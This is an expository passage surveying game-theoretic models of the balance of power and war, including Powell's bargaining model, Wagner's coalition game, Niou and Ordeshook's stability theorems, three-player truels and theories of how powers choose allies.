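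The results also depend on whose wars a study counts. Thompson's finding that unipolar years are the calmest applies to fighting between leading powers. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* that the United States intervened abroad significantly more often after 1990, when it no longer had an equal. A world with one dominant power may therefore be peaceful for other great powers but less so for small states.

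### The gap between power and benefits

By the 1990s, a researcher could find published support for almost any claim about the distribution of power and war. Wagner (1994) argued in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power* that the theory was also inconclusive, because different plausible premises imply that war is least likely when power is equal, that it is least likely when power is unequal, or that the distribution makes no difference. In his account, much depends on how many states have an interest in the outcome and on whether a compromise changes the balance of power itself. A state that gives up a fortress to avoid a war will be weaker when its opponent makes the next demand, and may not be able to hold the opponent to the bargain. This danger is much smaller if the state gives up something with no military value.

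Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, built a model for calculating the probability of war. Two states take turns making offers on how to divide a territory, and the state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or attack. The first state holds a share q of the territory and would win a war with probability p. The winner of a war takes the whole territory. Each state knows its own cost of fighting but not its opponent's.

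This uncertainty makes war possible. If both costs were known, the states would always find a division that both preferred to fighting. A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from a war, after subtracting its cost, than it has now. At most one of the two can be dissatisfied at any time. The other has to decide how much to concede, knowing that a small concession gives up little but may not prevent an attack.

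Powell's worked case treats every cost of war between zero and the value of the whole territory as equally likely. Suppose the first state holds half the territory but would win a war with a probability of 70 per cent. If the second state offers to let it have 60 per cent, the first will attack only if its cost is below 10 per cent of the territory's value, so the risk of war is 10 per cent. That is the best offer for a second state whose cost is 80 per cent. A second state whose cost is only 20 per cent would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. It concedes nothing, because the risk of war is then only 20 per cent. Averaged over all possible costs, the probability of war is 16 per cent.

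If d is the difference between p and q, ignoring its sign, the general result is

probability of war = d − d² when d is at most 1/2, and 1/4 when it is larger.

The probability of war therefore depends on the gap between power and benefits. If the first state has an 80 per cent chance of winning and holds 80 per cent of the territory, d is zero and there is no war, although power is very uneven. If the two states are equally strong but one holds 80 per cent of the territory, d is 0.3 and the probability of war is 21 per cent. An even distribution of power is the safest only when the benefits are evenly divided too. The maximum probability of a quarter comes from the particular costs that Powell assumed, but the result that there is no war at d = 0 holds for any state that does not prefer risk.

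This may explain some of the contradictory statistics. The tests compared the distribution of power with the frequency of war, but hardly any of them considered how the states had divided territory and other benefits. If power was even and benefits were uneven in one century, and the reverse in another, the same test could give opposite results. Powell did not show that this happened between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and he had no good way to measure how satisfied a state was with what it held.

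Other bargaining models give different answers. James Fearon studied one in which a state seizes something and its opponent must either accept the loss or go to war. In that model, the distribution of power has no effect on the probability of war. States cannot do this in Powell's model, because any use of force leads straight to war. Which model fits better depends on whether a state can seize what it wants before anyone responds.

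Powell's model has only two states, so we cannot use it to judge whether three or five would be safer. He explicitly set aside the argument that a larger number of states can form more coalitions to block a bid for dominance. He also kept the balance of power fixed while the states bargained. When one economy grows faster than another, the balance of power (p) shifts, but the division of benefits (q) stays where the last settlement left it. A gap can then open between p and q, even if both states were content with their shares a few years earlier.

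## Wagner's game of 1986: two to five powers can survive, and three are safest

Powell's model has only two states, so neither can look for an ally. A decade earlier, Wagner had built a model in which the outcome depends on which states ally with each other. He asked whether selfish states, with nobody to enforce their agreements, would let each other survive, and how many states such a system could contain.

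The actors move in turn, each knowing all earlier moves. They know the whole structure of the game, so nobody misjudges anyone's strength. An actor attacks by aiming its resources at another, and it can attack any other actor because distance plays no part. A victim can aim its own resources back, but if it faces two attackers and concentrates on one, the other is unopposed.

In Wagner's game, an unopposed attacker gradually absorbs its victim's resources and grows stronger as it does. Because conquest is gradual, an actor can change sides during a war, though changing targets also takes time. Actors cannot give resources away, and nothing obliges them to keep a promise.

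### Two attack one

The three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units can show how this works. Suppose, for illustration, that an unopposed attacker absorbs one unit a day and that changing targets takes four days. A and B attack C, which aims its forces at B and leaves A unopposed.

A grows by one unit a day. When A reaches 46, B turns on it, because A will have 50 by the time B can redirect its forces. If B waits one more day, A will be predominant and can destroy B next. B's 35 units and C's remaining 19 are together enough to defeat A. B saves C only because A would otherwise become too strong.

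A can foresee this, so it stops at 46. B may then go on taking resources from C until it has 46 too, but it must stop there for the same reason, since A would now come to C's rescue. C is left with 8 units. If an attacker absorbs r units a day and changing targets takes t days, each attacker has to stop rt units short of half, so in this illustration C keeps

100 − 2(50 − rt) = 2rt.

Wagner likewise concluded that how much the victim keeps depends on how fast attackers absorb resources and how long states need to redirect their forces, though he called the exact form of this result somewhat artificial. Oddly, the victim keeps less when states can react quickly. If B could redirect its forces in a single day, A and B could each safely grow to 49 units, leaving C with only 2.

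*A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes a long argument about whether states "bandwagon" (join the stronger side) or "balance" (join forces against it). O'Neill adds that much of American foreign policy has assumed that small countries bandwagon. In this example, B does both in a single war.

C may not stay weak. With 8 units it can give either A or B a majority, so A and C might attack B next. Resources could change hands for a long time without any player being eliminated, so the system is stable only in the sense that everyone survives. It may not be peaceful either. In the three-player bargaining model in *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016), war can break out under conditions where two players alone would always have a deal they both prefer to fighting.

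### Paying one attacker to stop

Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that C could do better if the rules allowed gifts. C could give A 10 units at the start, which would bring A to exactly 50 and leave C with 15 instead of 8.

The new division of 50, 35 and 15 is hard to upset. B and C together can only match A, so neither side can defeat the other as long as B and C stand together. B has become C's most reliable defender, because A would be predominant if it took even one more unit from anyone. C preferred to give units to A rather than B because B would have needed 15 to reach half, which would have left C with only 10.

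Wagner accepted the point only if B has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. If C hands over its resources slowly and in plain view, B can make a counteroffer, and B and C will both prefer to join against A if A tries to exploit C's gift. Wagner's original reasoning then applies again. A province, for example, might take months to change hands, which would give B plenty of time. Niou and Ordeshook built their own theory on such transfers.

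### From two actors to five

Wagner showed that constant-sum systems with two, three, four or five actors can all be stable, so stability does not require Kaplan's minimum of five. Whether a system is stable depends on how the actors divide the resources. Two actors, for example, are safe only if each has exactly half.

He also found that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number, and the example of A, B and C suggests why. If none of the three has more than half of the total, any two can stop the other, so each is useful to somebody as an ally. A fourth actor may not be useful to anyone. In a system of 30, 30, 30 and 10, a large actor that absorbs the small one has 40 units, still well short of half, so the other two have no urgent reason to intervene. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves in three partitions between 1772 and 1795, and all three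 were still great powers afterwards. Once the fourth actor is gone, the remaining three are in the same position as A, B and C. On this reasoning, larger systems can shrink to three members, but a system of three does not shrink further unless one actor becomes predominant.

That exception covers many cases, which is a reason to prefer more actors. If every division of 100 units were equally likely, one actor would start with more than half in 75 per cent of three-actor systems, 50 per cent of four-actor systems and about 31 per cent of five-actor systems. So three is the safest number for actors that already know none of them is predominant. Actors that do not yet know how strength will be divided might reasonably prefer five, although one or two of the five may turn out to be dispensable.

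For each number of actors, Wagner found at least one division that brings peace as well as survival. The more stable of these divisions are unequal, contrary to the common picture of a balance as a set of equal weights. For example, a division of 50, 35 and 15 can keep the peace because A dares not fight B and C together, and B dares not weaken C. The same would be true if B had 30 and C had 20, so B and C can gain or lose a little against each other without starting a war. But A has to stay at 50, because at 51 it can conquer everyone and at 49 the other two can attack it. It should still survive at 49, since all three actors would then have less than half.

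Wagner also distinguished a bipolar type of stable division from a multipolar one. Each has, to some degree, the properties that earlier writers claimed for it, so Waltz and his opponents may both have been partly right.

### Why rivalry helps and contracts can hurt

Wagner also found that conflict of interest makes a system more stable. C survives because B cannot tolerate A's gains. If B were content to be A's junior partner, or if A and B shared a cause that mattered more to them than their relative strength, B would have no reason to turn against A when A reached 46, and the two would go on to eliminate C. Friendship between two of the three powers may therefore benefit them both but lead to the elimination of the third.

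This is almost the reverse of the problem that many scholars of international cooperation studied in the 1980s. They asked how states could learn to cooperate, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both would be better off if neither did. Wagner thought that literature was irrelevant to his questions because his game has a different structure. A and B do have trouble trusting each other in his game, but C depends on them not solving that problem.

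An enforceable contract between A and B endangers C for the same reason, which is why Wagner wrote that binding agreements *may* reduce stability. The effect depends on which powers can make binding agreements with each other, and two attackers may find it easier to agree than all the powers in the system would.

Actors can make a promise credible without a court. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, mention a 2019 model by Fan in which actors can destroy some of their own power to show that they will be safe allies. Suppose A destroys 5 of its 40 units, which leaves it with 35, the same as B. If the two then eliminate C without absorbing its strength, neither can defeat the other, so A's sacrifice makes it safe for B to join the attack on C. A has less power than it started with, but its share of the total has risen from 40 to 50 per cent.

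### If rescue comes too late

Wagner's argument depends on B being able to redirect its forces in time. Suppose this takes B twelve days instead of four. If B joins the attack on C, A can absorb the 10 units it needs before B can stop it. B should foresee this and refuse to attack, so slow retargeting can prevent a joint war from starting. But it also makes B less able to rescue C. If A attacks C while B's forces are aimed elsewhere, and C cannot hold out alone, A will be predominant before B arrives. C is then safe only if B has its forces ready beforehand.

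Conquest might also happen all at once, so that nobody could change sides during the war. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this case in a 2008 model of juntas, the small groups that often rule after a coup. As Polborn and Polborn explain it, a stronger coalition removes its opponents in one step, and nobody can promise not to attack a partner afterwards. The weaker partner would be the next victim, so B refuses to join A, and C refuses to join anyone. All three survive, this time because nobody will start the war.

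Larger groups can survive sudden conquest too. Polborn and Polborn give the example of four actors with 20, 11, 7 and 3 units. If the strongest helps to remove any of the others, it will have more units than the remaining two combined. If the three weaker actors remove the strongest, the one with 11 units can then defeat the other two, which have 10 between them. Every possible attack therefore needs help from an actor that could be conquered afterwards. Exact equality can be more dangerous, because if three actors have the same strength, any two can remove the third and be left evenly matched, so neither has the fear that made B refuse.

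### If the stronger side can lose

In all these models the larger side always wins, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Polborn and Polborn keep the sudden removal of the loser but make the result of each battle uncertain. If the attackers have combined strength a and the defenders have d, then

probability that the attackers win = a^α / (a^α + d^α).

The number α measures how reliably strength decides battles. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the older models. When α is 1, a side with 60 per cent of the strength wins 60 per cent of the time.

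In the earlier example of A, B and C, if α is 2, A and B have a 90 per cent chance of winning if they attack C. A will then fight B, and B has about a 43 per cent chance of winning. Overall, B has a 39 per cent chance of ending up with everything, while peace would give it 35 per cent of the benefits of ruling. If B cares only about its average gain, it should join the attack, even though it knows that A will turn on it and probably win. B refuses only when α is above about 4.5.

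A higher α does not make the three actors safe, because one can start a war without first finding a partner. Suppose α is 6 and B attacks A alone. C would have refused to join B if asked beforehand, because peace gave it 25 per cent of the benefits. Once the war has started, C has under an 8 per cent chance of being the last survivor if it stays out, because it then has to fight the winner, probably A. If it helps B, its chance is nearly 11 per cent. So C joins, and B ends up with everything about 81 per cent of the time.

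Polborn and Polborn conclude that for most values of α no division of power among three actors is stable. Stability requires substantial differences in strength between all three, and battles that are neither too predictable nor too random. This agrees with Wagner about inequality but greatly weakens his case for three. One of their historical examples also counts against the idea that the third power will defend the one under attack. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three men who ruled Rome, and Mark Antony did not intervene. Octavian later defeated Antony as well.

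Their model rules out some ways C could protect itself. C cannot buy off an attacker, and once it has chosen a side, it cannot switch until the battle is over. If B had to absorb A's resources gradually, as in Wagner's game, C could fight alongside B at first and then change sides when B came close to holding half of all resources.

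## Niou and Ordeshook, 1986 to 1991: when every power is needed by some coalition

In 1986, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a theory that, unlike Wagner's, lets one actor give resources to another. Its simple test of which actors can survive works for any number of actors, while Wagner's results cover two to five. The fullest version of the theory is in the book by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989).

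As before, the total amount of resources is fixed, everybody knows how much everybody else has, distance plays no part, and the side with more resources wins without losing anything. But resources can pass from one actor to another instantly, by conquest or as a gift, so nobody can make a counteroffer while a gift is under way. And each actor wants as many resources as it can get but puts survival first. So no actor will help another get more than half of the total, because a predominant actor could then destroy its helpers.

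### Threats, counterthreats and gifts

A threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to redivide the resources so that all its members gain and somebody outside it loses. The threatened actor can answer with a counterthreat, a rival proposal that is backed by a different winning coalition and offers at least one of the attackers more than the attack would. Informally, a counterthreat is viable if its targets cannot break it up with an offer that puts the threatened actor under threat again.

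Suppose five actors have 20 units each, and A, B and C threaten to destroy D and E. If the attackers shared the 40 units equally, each would have about 33.3, and Riker expected such systems to shrink because of this temptation. But D and E can propose that A join them in attacking B and C instead, with A taking 30 of the 40 units and D and E taking 5 each. A would then have 50, so it deserts B and C.

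B and C cannot win A back with a better offer, because nobody will help A get more than half. They can still save themselves by giving A 15 units each, if A changes sides only for a better offer and prefers a gift to a war that would bring it the same amount. D and E then keep their 20 units each, while B and C are left with 5 each and would have done better to threaten nobody.

A threatened actor can also make a gift before anybody attacks. Suppose A has 120 units, B and C have 50 each, and D and E have 40 each. A and B threaten to destroy D. D could try to unite B, C and E against A, but a single refusal would ruin that plan. Instead, D can give A 30 units, which brings A to 150, half of the total, and leaves D with 10.

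A has no reason to refuse. It could not have gained more than 30 units from the attack, because B would not have let it pass 150, and now it gets those 30 without depending on B. The gift also ends the threat to D. Any further gain would make A predominant, so no actor will join it in another attack. B, C and E together have only 140 units, so they are not a winning coalition without A.

In this example, a threatened actor must give up 30 units to become safe, which is the difference between half of the total and what the largest actor already has. This amount is the same whichever actor gives it up, so if A and C had threatened B, B would have given up 30 units and kept 20. The transfer also protects the actors that did not contribute, so each of the four smaller actors would prefer that A threaten another one first.

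### The two theorems

An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. Niou and Ordeshook's first theorem is that a system is system stable if and only if every actor is essential. In the example with 300 units, A forms a minimal winning coalition with any one of the others, since 120 and 40 make 160. The four smaller actors form another, with 180 units, and would lose their majority if any one of them left. All five actors are therefore essential.

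An actor is essential if the others can be divided into two camps, neither of which has more than half of all the resources in the system. The actor can then give at least one camp a majority. If no such division is possible, one camp always wins without the actor's help, and the actor cannot rescue the other. It also cannot secure protection by transferring resources, because it never has enough to bring another actor up to half. To find out whether every actor is essential, it is enough to check the smallest, since a larger one could replace it in any coalition and contribute at least as much.

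The second theorem is that a system is resource stable only if one actor has exactly half of the total. If there are three or more actors and none has half, some winning coalition leaves at least one actor out, and its members can threaten to take a little from the outsider without any of them becoming predominant. If the outsider saves itself with a gift, as D did, the division still changes. When one actor has exactly half, this kind of threat is impossible. Every winning coalition has to include that actor, and the others will not join it because any gain would make it predominant.

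A system that is resource stable must also be system stable. *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that the division of resources in such a system cannot change, so no actor can fall to zero. But a system can be system stable without being resource stable. In the example with 300 units, every actor was safe before D made its gift, but the division could still change.

In the chapter *System stability and the balance of power* (1989), the three political scientists conclude that both kinds of stability are possible, which agrees with the intuition behind older balance-of-power theories. Hans Morgenthau, whom they quote at the start, went further and considered a balance of power inevitable among states that compete for power. The first theorem does not support him, because under many divisions of resources some actor is not needed by any coalition.

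### What two, three, four and five actors need

With two actors, leaving out the smaller one puts the larger in a camp by itself, and that camp must not have more than half of the total. So both actors are essential only if they are exactly equal. With three, the two larger actors can form a camp each when the smallest is left out, so all three are essential as long as neither of the larger two has more than half. Shares of 40, 35 and 25 meet this condition, and so do 49, 49 and 2.

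With four actors, the most even way to divide the three larger ones is to put the largest in one camp and the other two in the second. The largest must not have more than half, and neither must the other two together. The second condition is the same as requiring that the largest and the smallest together have at least half. If the actors are numbered from largest to smallest and R is the total, a system of four is stable when

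r₁ ≤ R/2 and r₁ + r₄ ≥ R/2.

This means a strong leader can make a weak state safer, provided that the leader has no more than half of all units. When four actors have 30, 30, 30 and 10 units, the smallest is dispensable, because it and one larger actor have only 40 between them. If the other three, A, B and C, instead have 45, 25 and 20, the actor with 10 is essential, because A faces a pair with 45 units and either side can win with the small actor's help. If A and B threaten the small actor, it can give A 5 units, which brings A to half of the total, and keep 5.

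Equal strength, however, gives four actors little protection. If each has 25 units, the largest and the smallest together have exactly half, so the condition only just holds. If one loses 3 units and the others gain one each, they have 26, 26, 26 and 22, and the weakest is dispensable although it is nearly as strong as the rest. When three of the four actors are equal, the fourth is safe only if it is at least as strong as each of them.

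With five actors, no single inequality covers every case, because the smallest can be the deciding member of several kinds of coalition. If four actors have 24 units each and the fifth has 4, the four can split into two camps of 48, and the fifth decides which camp wins. The fifth is essential however small it is, as long as the other four are equal. This gives some support to Burns's preference for an odd number of powers. But if the other four have 33, 22, 21 and 20 units, the fifth becomes dispensable. The strongest actor can then win with any one of the next three, while any two of those three fall short of half even with the fifth's help.

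A system of five can fail even more clearly. Suppose the actors have 120, 120, 120, 30 and 30 units, so that half the total of 420 is 210. Any two of the large actors win with 240 units, while one large actor and both small ones lose with 180. The small actors also cannot protect themselves by giving their units to a large actor, since it needs another 90 to reach half and they have only 60 between them. Both small actors are therefore dispensable, even though this system has the five members that Kaplan required. If the large actors destroy them and divide their units equally, the three survivors have 140 each and are all essential.

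To see how much the number of actors matters, suppose again that every division of the total is equally likely. Applying the first theorem then gives these chances, rounded to whole per cents:

| Number of actors | One actor has more than half | Nobody has more than half, but some actor is dispensable | Every actor is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Four | 50 | 25 | 25 |
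| Five | 31 | 36 | 32 |

Having five actors instead of three raises the chance of a stable system only from 25 to 32 per cent. Four are no better than three, because a predominant actor is less likely but the smallest actor may be dispensable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If no actor is predominant, a system of three is certain to be stable, which agrees with Wagner's finding, while a system of four is stable half of the time and a system of five slightly less often. Real divisions of power are not random, so the table cannot be used to estimate how likely any particular system is to last. But it suggests that the division of resources matters more than the number of actors.

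### A safe actor can still lose most of what it has

In the example with 300 units, all five actors survive after D's gift, so the system counts as stable even though D has lost three-quarters of its resources. A government that gave up three-quarters of its territory under threat would be unlikely to call its position stable. The first theorem implies only that an essential actor will not be eliminated.

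A fixed division does not guarantee peace. Two actors with exactly half each could fight for years without either gaining anything. The Iran-Iraq War came fairly close to this, lasting from 1980 to 1988 and leaving the border about where it had been. Peace does not guarantee survival either, since Germany absorbed Austria in March 1938 without a battle.

### Survival without enforceable agreements

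The 1986 theory describes proposals and counterproposals, but it does not specify the order of moves or explain why partners would carry out their agreements. This is a weakness because nobody can make the states in the theory keep their promises. Niou and Ordeshook therefore published a noncooperative version in 1990.

Niou and Ordeshook wanted to know whether self-interest is enough to keep states independent, or stability depends on restraints from economic interdependence and international institutions. They considered two ways of protecting states. Under a balance of power, a state helps a victim when that prevents another state from becoming too strong. Under collective security, every state opposes any attacker, whoever the victim is.

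Their finding that all states can keep their sovereignty in at least one abstract model refutes the view that competing states can never all be safe without a higher authority. It does not show that states will behave this way, and a game may have other equilibria in which some of them disappear. Collective security in particular depends on expectations. If each state expects the others to punish an attacker, nobody attacks, but a state that expects to be the only one helping the victim has good reason not to help.

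Niou and Ordeshook (1991), in *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems*, use the same game to explain alliances. They define an alliance as a set of countries that follow collective security strategies towards each other but not towards outsiders. Members do not attack each other, and they help any member that is attacked.

Some winning coalitions, including some minimal ones, cannot become stable alliances under this definition. The example of three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units suggests why. If A and B destroyed C, nobody would be left to punish A for attacking B. Any two-member alliance has this problem once it has no enemy left, which is a reason to doubt Riker's expectation that states will form the smallest coalition able to win.

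By contrast, alliances among smaller states can be stable, such as the one between B and C against A in the division of 50, 35 and 15. Niou and Ordeshook also found that a system can be stable without dividing into two opposing blocs, which is a useful correction to discussions of alliances that begin with 1914 or the Cold War.

Finally, they showed that only certain countries can act as the balancer, or holder of the balance, so not every state could have played Britain's traditional role in Europe. When Ordeshook and colleagues dropped the assumption that distance plays no part, they found a basic conflict between the ideas of a balancer and a central power. For example, an island state can wait before choosing a side, but a state in the middle of a continent has neighbours in several directions and may have to act before it knows what they intend. The book starts from *Basic elements of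 a model and definitions of stability* and ends by applying the theory to Europe's great powers between 1871 and 1914.

### Why a stable balance might still fail

D's gift of 30 units looks less necessary if the attackers think further ahead. In the system of five equal powers, B and C threatened D and E and finished with only 5 units each. If B and C had foreseen this, they would not have made the threat, and D and E would have kept all their units.

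In *The Balance of Power*, an article with the same title as the 1989 book, Shale Horowitz (2001) argued that the balancing mechanism is much more powerful in theory than earlier writers had realized. Horowitz compared two assumptions about how states deter an attack. The stricter one requires every threatened country to be able to act as a crucial partner in a coalition that deters the attack. Even under this assumption, all members of minimal winning coalitions are certain to keep everything they have. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, such countries were certain only to survive.

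The weaker assumption, which Horowitz calls the traditional one, requires only that some coalition be available to deter any threat, whether or not the victim contributes to it. Under this assumption, even countries that belong to no minimal winning coalition keep all their resources. Suppose five actors have 120, 120, 120, 30 and 30 units, and two of the large ones, A and B, threaten a small one. The third large actor, C, could offer A up to 90 of B's units to attack B instead, far more than A could gain from the small actor. If B expects such an offer, it may leave the small actor alone, even though the small actor has nothing to contribute.

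It is doubtful that this would protect a dispensable state in practice. A and C could combine against B even if B had attacked nobody, so the small actor is safer only if the attack makes that combination more likely. A and B might also act before C could make its offer. The difference between Horowitz's results and the first theorem therefore depends on how reliably large powers will oppose an attack on a state they do not need.

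Since the mechanism works so well in theory, its failures in history need another explanation, and Horowitz listed several. One is uncertainty combined with a taste for risk. If a government does not know whether the other powers will unite against it, a cautious leader will hold back, but one who likes risk may attack. Too much dislike of conflict is also dangerous, because powers may then fail to help a victim even when helping is in their interest.

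Technology that favours attack can cause failure, because rescue may come too late. Economic growth can change the actors' shares without any attack. If an actor with exactly half of the total grows even slightly faster than the rest, it becomes predominant, so growth turns a frozen division into the most dangerous one possible. Ordeshook and colleagues added growth to the theory in their work on preventive war.

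Horowitz also mentioned rigidities in how states form alliances and rivalries, which can be technological or political. These bear directly on the first theorem, because an actor counts as essential if some coalition needs it, even if that coalition's members would never work together. In the system of 45, 25, 20 and 10, the smallest actor has several possible coalitions and might not be badly hurt if one were politically impossible. In the system with four actors of 24 units and one of 4, the small actor always needs two of the large ones on its side. If the four divide permanently into two hostile pairs, its help remains valuable to both. But if three of them become close allies, the fourth cannot protect it alone, and it is as exposed as if nobody needed it.

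These factors can also reinforce each other. A few weeks of hesitation may do no harm if conquest takes a year, but could be fatal if it takes ten days. Horowitz thought that researchers testing balance-of-power theory should therefore try to establish which factors matter most. This would probably be more useful than another comparison of polarity with the frequency of war, since two systems with the same number of powers can differ in all of these factors.

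### Games played over the internet

The seven-player internet game in *Balance of Power and System Stability* (1998) was a compromise between theory and history. Its players were human, and their world resembled the formal models but was much more complicated. Douglas Van Belle of the University of New Orleans, who designed the study, turned four propositions about the distribution of power, the number of actors and stability into five hypotheses he could test with the data.

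The hypotheses gave clear statistical results when Van Belle examined one relationship at a time. When the analysis included several factors together, the results were modestly surprising, and Van Belle suggested further work on both the theory and the evidence. This is a reason not to test the theorems with simple correlations. Whether an actor is essential depends on every actor's resources at once, so neither the number of actors nor the size of the largest can be expected to predict survival well without the other.

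Van Belle's *Regime change and system stability* (2000), a second study with a seven-player simulation, found that changes of domestic regime increased the threats to actors' survival, even though the simulation was designed to emphasize the international system rather than domestic politics. Niou and Ordeshook's theorems leave out such changes, treating each state as a single player whose aims never change. A new government may keep all of its predecessor's resources and still refuse to help a state that was counting on it, which would end the coalition without changing the distribution of resources.

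## Three powers: duels, triangles and the danger of two against one

In a system of three powers, a state whose ally changes government and withdraws its help has nobody else to turn to. Its safety depends on which two powers ally with each other. Theorists have used shooting games, theories of small groups and bargaining models to study how powers choose sides, and they disagree about whether the third power will help a state under attack.

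### The three-player duel

The economist Martin Shubik analysed a duel among three people in 1954 and later named it a truel. Suppose A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits 50 per cent. They draw lots for a fixed firing order and take turns until only one is left. Each wants to be the survivor, and anyone may fire into the air on their turn.

C should fire into the air while both rivals are alive. If C hit B, A would certainly kill C with the next shot. If C hit A, B would have the next shot, and C's chance of surviving would be 11 per cent. A and B shoot at each other because each is the other's most dangerous opponent, and C then has the first shot at whichever of them survives.

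Half the time A comes before B in the order. A kills B, and C has one shot at A, which succeeds half the time. Otherwise B fires at A first and hits 80 per cent of the time. C, firing first, then beats B with probability

0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.556,

because two misses put them back where they started. If B misses, A kills B and C again has one shot at A. The chances of survival are therefore

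A's chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. B's is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.444 = 17.8 per cent, and C's is the remaining 52.2 per cent.

Shubik applied the idea to countries. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, he argued that a weak country can benefit from a conflict between two stronger ones.

The size of C's advantage depends on the rules. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* used the same three hit rates but chose the next shooter at random before every shot. C is then no longer sure of getting the first shot at whichever of A and B survives, so it does better to fire at A, the opponent it would least like to face alone. If all three fire at once, A aims at B while B and C aim at A. B always dies and A survives one time in ten, so C is usually the only survivor after the first round.

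| Rule | A (100%) | B (80%) | C (50%) | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order drawn once, C fires into the air | 30.0 | 17.8 | 52.2 | 0 |
| Shooter redrawn each time, all aim at their strongest rival | 29.0 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 0 |
| Shooter redrawn each time, targets picked at random | 43.5 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 0 |
| All fire at once at their strongest rival | 5 | 0 | 90 | 5 |

When the shooter is redrawn before each shot, B's chance of survival is the same whether the players choose their targets carefully or at random. Careful targeting only lowers A's chance and raises C's, because nobody aims at C.

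These hit rates favor the weakest player, however. Amengual and Toral considered every possible trio under the redrawn order and found that players who never missed won most often. Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev (2024) also found an equilibrium of the fixed-order game in which the strongest player is most likely to survive. In that equilibrium, A and B hold their fire and leave C to shoot at one of them, because everybody loses if all three hold their fire in a row.

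Too much strength can still be a handicap. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson lets the players choose their own hit rates, one after another, before a game with a redrawn firing order. The first player can choose perfect aim without penalty but chooses 50 per cent. If the first player chose any higher rate, both rivals would choose slightly lower rates than that and fire at that player, whose chance of winning would fall from a quarter to a sixth.

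The outcome also depends on how much ammunition the players have. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) describes a result from a 1997 survey by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, in which three players who never miss fire in turn and have one bullet each. The first player fires into the air and no longer threatens anyone, so the other two fight each other and two of the three players survive. With unlimited bullets, all three may survive, because whoever kills a rival becomes the next target.

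That restraint breaks down if the players know how many rounds there will be. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) studied players who never miss and who want first to survive and second to have as few surviving rivals as possible. In equilibrium, somebody always shoots. Over several rounds, one player survives if they fire in turn, and nobody survives if they fire simultaneously. An enforceable agreement could save all three when they fire simultaneously. This agreement includes the third power, unlike the contract between two attackers in Wagner's game.

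### Who joins whom

The players in these truels cannot form alliances. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory about which two members of a group of three will form a coalition. He assumed that each member wants to control the others, that controlling two is better than controlling one, and that the stronger partner in a coalition controls the weaker.

Suppose actors A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units. B is already stronger than C, so it gains nothing from a coalition with A, but with C it can control A. C gains from joining either of them. Caplow therefore predicts that C will join A or B, but that A and B will not combine. The weakest actor is in both predicted coalitions, much as the weakest shot often survives a truel. If all three are equal, any two may combine. If A is stronger than B and C together, no coalition forms, because B and C cannot control A and A needs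 no ally.

Caplow's members stay in the group after losing, whereas a defeated state may disappear. Randall Schweller considered what victory does to the winners. In an example that Dylan Motin repeats in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, three powers have 9, 6 and 3 units. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the middle power, it finishes with about 5 units against 13. If it helps the middle power defeat the strongest, it finishes with 6 against 12. It should therefore side with the middle power, although it ends up badly outmatched either way. The example is flawed because the two weaker powers together only equal the strongest, so under the simplest rule of war they could hold it off but not defeat it.

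Schweller's main case, in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), was the period from 1936 to the end of the Second World War, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles. He argues that alignments depend on intentions as well as strength. Two powers dissatisfied with the existing order may combine to overturn it, even if one is a danger to the other. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, and less than two years later Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Motin doubts that the system was tripolar, because Schweller's figures for 1940 put France among the three leading military powers.

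In a 1981 article, the political scientist Lowell Dittmer classified triangles by who was on good terms with whom, rather than by strength. In a "ménage à trois" all three countries are friendly. In a "stable marriage" two are friendly and both are hostile to the third, the outcast. In a "romantic triangle" one country, the pivot, is friendly with two others that are hostile to each other. The pivot has the best position because both others need its goodwill, and the outcast has the worst. A country should therefore try to become the pivot, and an outcast should try to win over one of the partners. The United States came close to being the pivot in the early 1970s, when it improved relations with both China and the Soviet Union.

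Dittmer and Caplow can disagree about the same three countries. In the example of 40, 35 and 25, Caplow rules out an alliance between A and B, but Dittmer's scheme allows a marriage between them that leaves C as the outcast. That marriage is the danger for C, and whether it lasts depends on what A and B expect to happen once C is gone.

### Will the third power help the victim?

Robert Powell's book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models a third state that can join an attacker, help the victim or wait. Joining the stronger side makes victory more likely, but the third state must then divide the gains with a stronger partner. Powell found no general tendency to balance. States sometimes helped the weaker side, but they also joined the stronger one or stood aside.

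The choice between allies can be close. Suppose A has 40 units of strength, B has 35 and C has 25. A attacks B, C must pick a side, and the winners share all 100 units in proportion to their strength. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength, C can join A for a 65 per cent chance of getting 25/65 of the total, or join B for a 60 per cent chance of getting 25/60. Both are worth 25 units on average, which is what C already has. In Polborn and Polborn's formula, a higher α makes the stronger side more likely to win. When α is 2, C does slightly better with A (29.8 units against 28.8), and when α is 6, slightly better with B (38.3 against 37.5). With differences this small, an old grudge or modest losses from fighting could change C's choice. The calculation also assumes that the winners do not turn on each other, and a state that expects them to has more reason to avoid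 the stronger partner.

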